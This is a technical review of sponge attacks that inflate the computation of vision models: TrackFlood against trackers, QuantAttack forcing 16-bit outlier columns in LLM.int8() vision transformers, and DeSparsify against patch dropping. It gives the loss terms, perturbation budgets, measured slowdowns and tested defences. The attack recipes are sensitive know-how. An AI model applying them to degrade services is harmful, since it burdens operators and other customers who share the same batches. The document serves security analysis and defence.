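Some newer detectors are trained to avoid duplicate boxes. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 still propose a box for every grid cell, 8,400 in total for a typical image. Their training assigns each real object to one of these boxes, so the network learns to give neighbouring boxes low scores. RT-DETR, which uses a transformer, always outputs 300 predictions. During training, a matching procedure pairs each real object with one prediction, and the network learns to mark the others as empty. The matching requires known objects, so it isn't part of normal use.

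These detectors have no NMS step for Phantom Sponges to slow down, and they do the same computation whatever the image contains. They are now fast enough for real-time use on small devices, though Wang and colleagues still considered detectors without NMS far too slow for this in 2024. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful board than the NX, the smallest YOLOv10 and an object tracker together take about 6 milliseconds or less for nearly every frame.

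There is little evidence of how many systems in use have switched away from NMS. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark in which 11 of 12 detectors relied on NMS, but it dates from 2021 and covers only models for underwater robots. Among recent YOLO versions, YOLOv11 still uses NMS, while YOLOv10 and YOLO26 do not. Older versions also remain in use, and Xia and colleagues name a driving system that runs YOLOv5 as an example target.

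Removing NMS doesn't protect the stages after the detector. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacks the object tracker, which links detections from frame to frame so that a car keeps the same identity as it moves. For each frame, a typical tracker compares every tracked object with every new detection, then looks for the best overall pairing. With T tracked objects and D detections, this requires T × D comparisons, and finding the best pairing can take time proportional to the cube of the larger number. Phantoms can also become tracked objects, and the tracker then keeps looking for them for up to 30 frames, which adds work on later images.

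The TrackFlood loss has one term that increases the number of detections and another that spreads them across the image, so that the tracker treats them as separate objects. The team computed a universal perturbation for each detector on driving videos from the KITTI dataset and tested it on 593 other frames. They ran everything on the Jetson AGX Orin.

The detector's own time stayed within 1 percent of normal. With changes of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, a standard limit for perturbations that people don't notice, the total time for detection and tracking rose by these factors with ByteTrack, a widely used tracker:

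- 1.47 with YOLOv10
- 1.18 with YOLO26
- 1.09 with RT-DETR

No frame missed the 33-millisecond deadline. The whole process normally takes only a few milliseconds with the small YOLO models, so even a 47 percent increase leaves plenty of time.

The team also ran a stress test with changes of up to 32 brightness levels. YOLOv10 with ByteTrack then took 6.9 times as long and missed the deadline on 62 percent of frames. With another tracker, OC-SORT, it took 13.5 times as long and missed every deadline. YOLOv10 produced an average of 238 detections per frame in this test, below Ultralytics' default limit of 300. A tracker can therefore fail with far fewer false boxes than it takes to slow NMS on a GPU.

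As a defence, Gu and colleagues placed an admission cap between the detector and the tracker, which limits how many detections reach the tracker. Under the weaker attack, a cap of 10 detections per frame reduced RT-DETR's slowdown factor from 1.08 to 1.01, but it let through only 42 percent of the detections in clean images. That loss outweighs the benefit, because the 8 percent delay had caused no missed deadlines. With YOLO26, which reports fewer objects, a cap of 5 reduced the factor from 1.17 to 1.03 and kept 67 percent of detections.

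Limits inside the tracker have worked better against a stronger attack. SlowTrack (2024), which targets detection and tracking together, increased ByteTrack's time from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds per frame on the same type of board. In their survey, Gu and colleagues report that a defence called TrackShield cut that time to 12.6 milliseconds by limiting the objects and detections that enter each comparison. Removing likely phantoms from the tracker's memory cut the time further, to 6.3 milliseconds. The tracker still lost accuracy under the attack, because the limits reduce its work without restoring the correct detections. Neither defence has yet been tested against an attacker who knows the limits and gives the phantoms higher scores than the real objects.

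## QuantAttack: forcing a compressed vision transformer into higher precision

QuantAttack increases the resources needed to run the network itself, whereas Phantom Sponges slows the step after it. In some compressed models, the precision of the arithmetic depends on the input, so an attacker can alter an image to force more of the arithmetic into higher precision, which uses more resources.

Quantization means storing a network's numbers in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers instead of 16-bit floating-point numbers. This halves the memory the numbers need, and many chips multiply 8-bit integers faster. The integers run only from −127 to 127, so the software first has to scale the original numbers. A common method multiplies every number in a group by 127, divides it by the largest magnitude in the group, and rounds. If the largest magnitude is 2, a value of 0.1 becomes 6. If the largest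 is 60, the same 0.1 becomes 0. An unusually large value, called an outlier, can therefore make all the other values in its group less precise.

Static quantization methods set the scales in advance from a small set of sample inputs, while dynamic methods calculate them as the model runs. QuantAttack targets *LLM.int8()*, a dynamic method that Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) designed for large language models. They found that in models of up to 13 billion parameters, outliers occur in at most seven columns of a layer's input. Keeping only those columns in 16 bits preserved accuracy and cut memory use by about half. The method also works on images. When Baras and colleagues tested a vision transformer on 5,000 photographs, it classified 80.51 percent correctly with quantization and 80.59 percent without it.

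### How one value moves a whole column

Each layer multiplies an input matrix by a matrix of weights. In a vision transformer, the rows of the input matrix stand for pieces of the image. ViT, the standard model of this kind, cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and adds one summary row, which makes 197 rows. The columns hold features, the numbers that the network has computed for every patch. For each layer, LLM.int8() goes through these steps:

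1. Find every column that contains at least one value with a magnitude above 6.
2. Multiply those columns by the matching weights in 16-bit precision.
3. Convert the other columns and their weights to 8-bit integers and multiply those.
4. Convert the 8-bit result back to 16 bits and add the two results.

Take an input with two patches and three features:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
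| Patch 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Patch 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.0 |

Suppose the weights for the three columns are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. No value exceeds 6, so the layer does everything in 8 bits. Apart from rounding, the results are 0.6 for patch 1 and 1.0 for patch 2. Now an attacker raises the 2.0 to 6.5. Column 2 becomes an outlier column, and the calculation splits into a 16-bit part and an 8-bit part:

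Patch 1: 2.6 (16-bit) − 0.2 (8-bit) = 2.4

Patch 2: −0.2 (16-bit) + 1.2 (8-bit) = 1.0

The change to patch 1 leaves the result for patch 2 the same, but moves a third of patch 2's multiplications to 16 bits. In ViT, a single value above 6 also moves the other 196 values in its column to 16 bits.

### The two terms of the loss

Baras and colleagues compute the perturbation with projected gradient descent, using a loss with two terms:

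L = L_quant + λ · L_class

The first term creates outliers. For every quantized layer, it takes the four largest values in each column and looks at those still below the threshold of 6:

L_quant = sum over layers of (1/4h) · Σ (|x| − 70)²

Here h is the number of columns and x is one of the selected values. Lowering the term pushes these values towards 70. A value that exceeds 6 drops out of the sum, just as a phantom box does once it passes the filter in Phantom Sponges.

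Baras and colleagues chose the target of 70 by experiment, although 6 is enough. In their supplementary tests, a target of 7 produced 14.3 times the clean number of outliers, and a target of 70 produced 16.8 times. A likely reason is that, with squared distance, a higher target spreads the effort more evenly across values. With a target of 7, a value of 1 gets over five times as strong a push as a value of 5.9, which has almost crossed the threshold, while with a target of 70 the two get nearly the same push. However, the higher target also reduced the share of predictions that survived from 98 to 90 percent.

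The second term preserves the model's answers. It is the average squared difference between the class scores for the attacked image and those for the clean one:

L_class = (1/M) · Σ (attacked score − clean score)²

where M is the number of classes. Baras and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 50.

### Why only the last three blocks respond

A vision transformer of this size passes its data through 12 blocks, each with six linear layers of the kind that LLM.int8() quantizes. Four belong to the attention part, which combines information from different patches. Three of these compute the queries, keys and values, and the fourth combines the results. The remaining two linear layers form a feedforward network that processes each patch separately. QuantAttack created new outliers in only 9 of the 72 linear layers: the fourth attention layer and both feedforward layers in each of blocks 10, 11 and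 12.

Baras and colleagues attribute this to layer normalization, which rescales each row before it enters the query, key and value layers, and again before the first feedforward layer:

y = γ · (x − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

The network learns γ and β during training, and β is small enough to ignore here. Scaling up every value in a row doesn't help an attacker, because the standard deviation grows with them. To exceed 6, a value must be more than 6/γ standard deviations from its row's mean. That is 12 standard deviations when γ is 0.5 and 3 when γ is 2.

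In the normalization before the feedforward network, γ is below 1 in the first nine blocks and much higher in the last three, where the attack succeeds. In the normalization before the attention layers, γ stays low in every block, and the query, key and value layers never gain outliers. These values convincingly match the results for layers that receive normalized input directly. They explain less about the fourth attention layer and the second feedforward layer, whose input passes through other calculations first. Baras and colleagues suggest that these calculations allow large values to build up, but the first nine blocks contain the same calculations and gained no outliers.

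### What the extra precision costs

The main tests used the base versions of ViT and DeiT, a similar model with a different training method, on an Nvidia RTX 3090 GPU. Baras and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each of 500 ImageNet photographs, changing no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. They also tried perturbations that each apply to a whole class of images or to all images. They computed those on 250 images, tested them on 500 others, and allowed changes of up to 32 levels.

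| Model and perturbation | Outliers, clean → attacked | Memory | Time | Energy | Predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, one per image | 237 → 3,990 | +17% | +9% | +7% | 90% |
| ViT, one per class | 237 → 869 | +11% | +3% | +4% | 83% |
| ViT, universal | 237 → 736 | +2% | +3% | +4% | 73% |
| DeiT, one per image | 1,521 → 8,094 | +29% | +9% | +6% | 89% |
| DeiT, universal | 1,521 → 3,429 | +12% | +3% | +3% | 81% |

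The paper's text describes the first result as "1681% more outliers", but 3,990 is 16.8 times 237, an increase of about 1,580 percent. The absolute energy figures must cover many runs, because using about 300 joules in 20 milliseconds would require 15 kilowatts, so only the percentages are useful.

Preserving the model's predictions weakens QuantAttack only a little, which was not true of Phantom Sponges. With λ at zero, ViT kept 26 percent of its predictions and had 17.6 times as many outliers as on clean images. With λ at 500, it kept 97.8 percent of its predictions and had 15.2 times as many outliers. The added time fell from 9.0 to 7.2 percent.

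The damage is small, however. ViT's processing time rose from 20.1 to 21.9 milliseconds, while the Phantom Sponges attack that kept 77 percent of detections added 10.8 milliseconds to YOLOv5's 24.0. The 17 percent increase in memory is about 15 megabytes, on a card with 24 gigabytes. Baras and colleagues warn of delayed alarms from surveillance cameras and accidents with self-driving cars, but a delay of 1.8 milliseconds would rarely matter in either case. A steady 7 percent increase in energy use could matter more on a drone or other battery-powered device.

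Larger changes to the image increase resource use more. In the December 2023 version of the paper, Baras and colleagues allowed a much larger perturbation and reported 23 percent more memory and 11 percent more time. When they stopped trying to hide the change, the image looked like pure noise, and memory rose by 70 percent, time by 25 percent and energy by 12 percent. The final paper gives the same three figures as the 2023 version. A service could easily reject such images, and an attacker who doesn't need to hide could send more of them instead.

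The attack had less effect on models built for other tasks, even without the term that preserves answers. The detector OWLv2 took 4.9 percent longer and used 2.7 percent more energy. YOLOS, another detector, had almost seven times as many outliers but took only 3.4 percent longer, with 9.3 percent more energy and 1 percent more memory. The paper's text gives the 4.9 percent as OWLv2's increase in energy and the 9.3 percent as YOLOS's increase in memory, but its table lists them as increases in time and energy, respectively. The image-captioning model GIT slowed by 0.2 percent and the speech recogniser Whisper by 1.4 percent.

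### Why so many outliers take so little time

One reason is that 63 of the 72 linear layers gain no outliers. In ViT, each feedforward layer has four times as many weights as an attention layer, so the nine affected layers do about 19 percent of the multiplications in all the linear layers. Even if every column in those nine moved to 16 bits, about four fifths of that work would not change.

The other part is that 8-bit arithmetic saves little time in a model this small. Dettmers and colleagues timed layers of language models at several widths. At a width of 768 columns, the same as ViT's, multiplying in 8 bits was no faster than in 16. The complete LLM.int8() procedure was about seven times slower than plain 16-bit multiplication because it also had to find the outliers, convert the numbers and combine the results. It was faster than 16-bit multiplication only at the widths of models with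 13 billion parameters or more. *Rotated Runtime Smooth* (2024), which proposes another way to handle outliers, also notes that LLM.int8() can be slower than ordinary 16-bit inference.

If ViT behaves like those layers, most of its running time is overhead that the attack hardly changes. This fits the measurements, in which the per-image attack on ViT added 7.5 times as many outliers as the universal one but only 2.9 times as much delay. If so, an operator who cares mainly about speed could gain more by switching LLM.int8() off than by defending it, since the reason to use it on a small model is to save memory.

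The attack could be worse on large language models, where 8-bit arithmetic does save time. On layers the size of those in a 175-billion-parameter model, LLM.int8() was 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit multiplication, and an attacker might be able to remove that gain. *OASIS* (2025), a different mixed-precision design for language models, gives an idea of how many outliers this might take. Raising their share from 0.5 to 1 percent made almost no difference to speed, but at 10 percent the outlier calculation became the bottleneck. Baras and colleagues named language models as future work in both versions of their paper.

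### Other people's images in the same batch

A cloud service often processes several customers' images together. LLM.int8() stacks them into one matrix, so 16 images give ViT 3,152 rows. An outlier in one image moves its column to 16 bits for all the others, just as patch 1 did to patch 2 in the example. One customer can therefore increase the resources needed to process everyone's images.

One attacked image raised memory use by 11.7 percent over a clean batch when the batch held two images, and by 3.5 percent when it held 16. Baras and colleagues think that a large batch already has natural outliers in many of the columns that the attacker tries to move. Larger batches would then give some protection, but those natural outliers also reduce the savings from quantization. Because the attack weakens as other customers' images are added to the batch, its mechanism is more interesting than the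 threat it poses.

The attacker also needs to know the model. Perturbations computed on DeiT raised ViT's outliers by only 10 percent, and those computed on ViT raised DeiT's by 11 percent, with no increase in processing time in either case. Computing perturbations on both models together restored most of the effect, increasing processing time by 7 percent on ViT and 7.5 percent on DeiT. As with Phantom Sponges, this approach helps only an attacker who can guess which models to include.

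### Limiting the 16-bit columns

The defence that Baras and colleagues tested limits the share of columns each layer can process in 16-bit precision. It picks outlier columns at random up to that limit and reduces the large values in the remaining outlier columns to below 6. With a limit of 3 percent, the number of outliers in attacked images fell from 4,000 to 380, and accuracy on 10,000 clean images fell from 80.89 to 80.62 percent. With a limit of 5 percent, there were 503 outliers and accuracy was 80.86 percent. The main text gives the remaining increase as 251 percent, which matches none of the limits in the supplement's table.

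Baras and colleagues don't report how well the model classifies attacked images under this cap. Because the cap chooses columns at random, an image full of artificial outliers could displace the natural ones that the model needs. An attack meant to increase computation might then reduce accuracy.

Static quantization avoids the extra resource use because its precision doesn't depend on the input, but the attack can change more of its predictions. Without the term that preserves predictions, the attack left ViT and DeiT with 10 or 11 percent of their original predictions under two static methods, PTQ4ViT and RepQ-ViT. Under LLM.int8(), ViT kept 26 percent and DeiT 20 percent. The static methods probably do worse because the sample images used to set their scales don't produce the extreme values that the attack does. The attacker has to compute the perturbation for the quantization method in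 use, since one made against LLM.int8() left at least 84 percent of ViT's predictions intact under either static method.

LLM.int8() remains easy to use. Hugging Face's *Quickstart* guide to the bitsandbytes software library lists it first among the library's three main features, and Hugging Face's *bitsandbytes* page calls the library the easiest option for 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. There is no good count of how many systems run LLM.int8(), let alone how many run it on vision models. Nobody appears to have published an independent retest of QuantAttack. The September 2026 survey by Gu and colleagues describes the attack in one clause and adds no new measurement.

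### DeSparsify: making a transformer keep every patch

The group got larger increases in energy use by attacking a different way of saving computation. Some vision transformers drop patches that seem unimportant, such as empty sky, as the image passes through the blocks. *DeSparsify* (Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues, 2024) prevents this, again using one loss term for the attack and another to preserve the original predictions. Baras, Elovici and Shabtai were among the co-authors.

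They attacked three mechanisms for dropping patches on a small version of DeiT. One of them, ATS, samples patches according to importance scores, so a patch with a very high score takes many of the draws and others get none. The attack makes the scores nearly equal, which spreads the draws over more patches. Operations per image rose by 36 percent, from 3.09 to 4.20 billion. The model does 4.6 billion operations when it keeps every patch, so the attack undid 74 percent of the computation saved by ATS, which is the paper's headline figure. Energy use rose by 72 percent and memory by 37 percent, while accuracy stayed at 88 percent. The time per image rose by only 8 percent, from 12.8 to 13.8 milliseconds.

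Again, the optimisation was already slow before the attack. Without ATS, the same model took 10.9 milliseconds and used about a third less energy than it did with ATS under attack. Such an attack can therefore leave the operator worse off than with no optimisation, because the model still runs the selection procedure after losing most of its benefit.

Another mechanism, A-ViT, uses a single neuron's output to decide when to drop a patch, and the attack made it keep every patch. The available versions of A-ViT and the third mechanism, AdaViT, only set dropped patches to zero and still process them, so the saving that the attack undoes is theoretical. For ATS, capping the number of patches in each block at the average for clean images returned the attacked model to 3.17 billion operations without reducing its accuracy on clean images.
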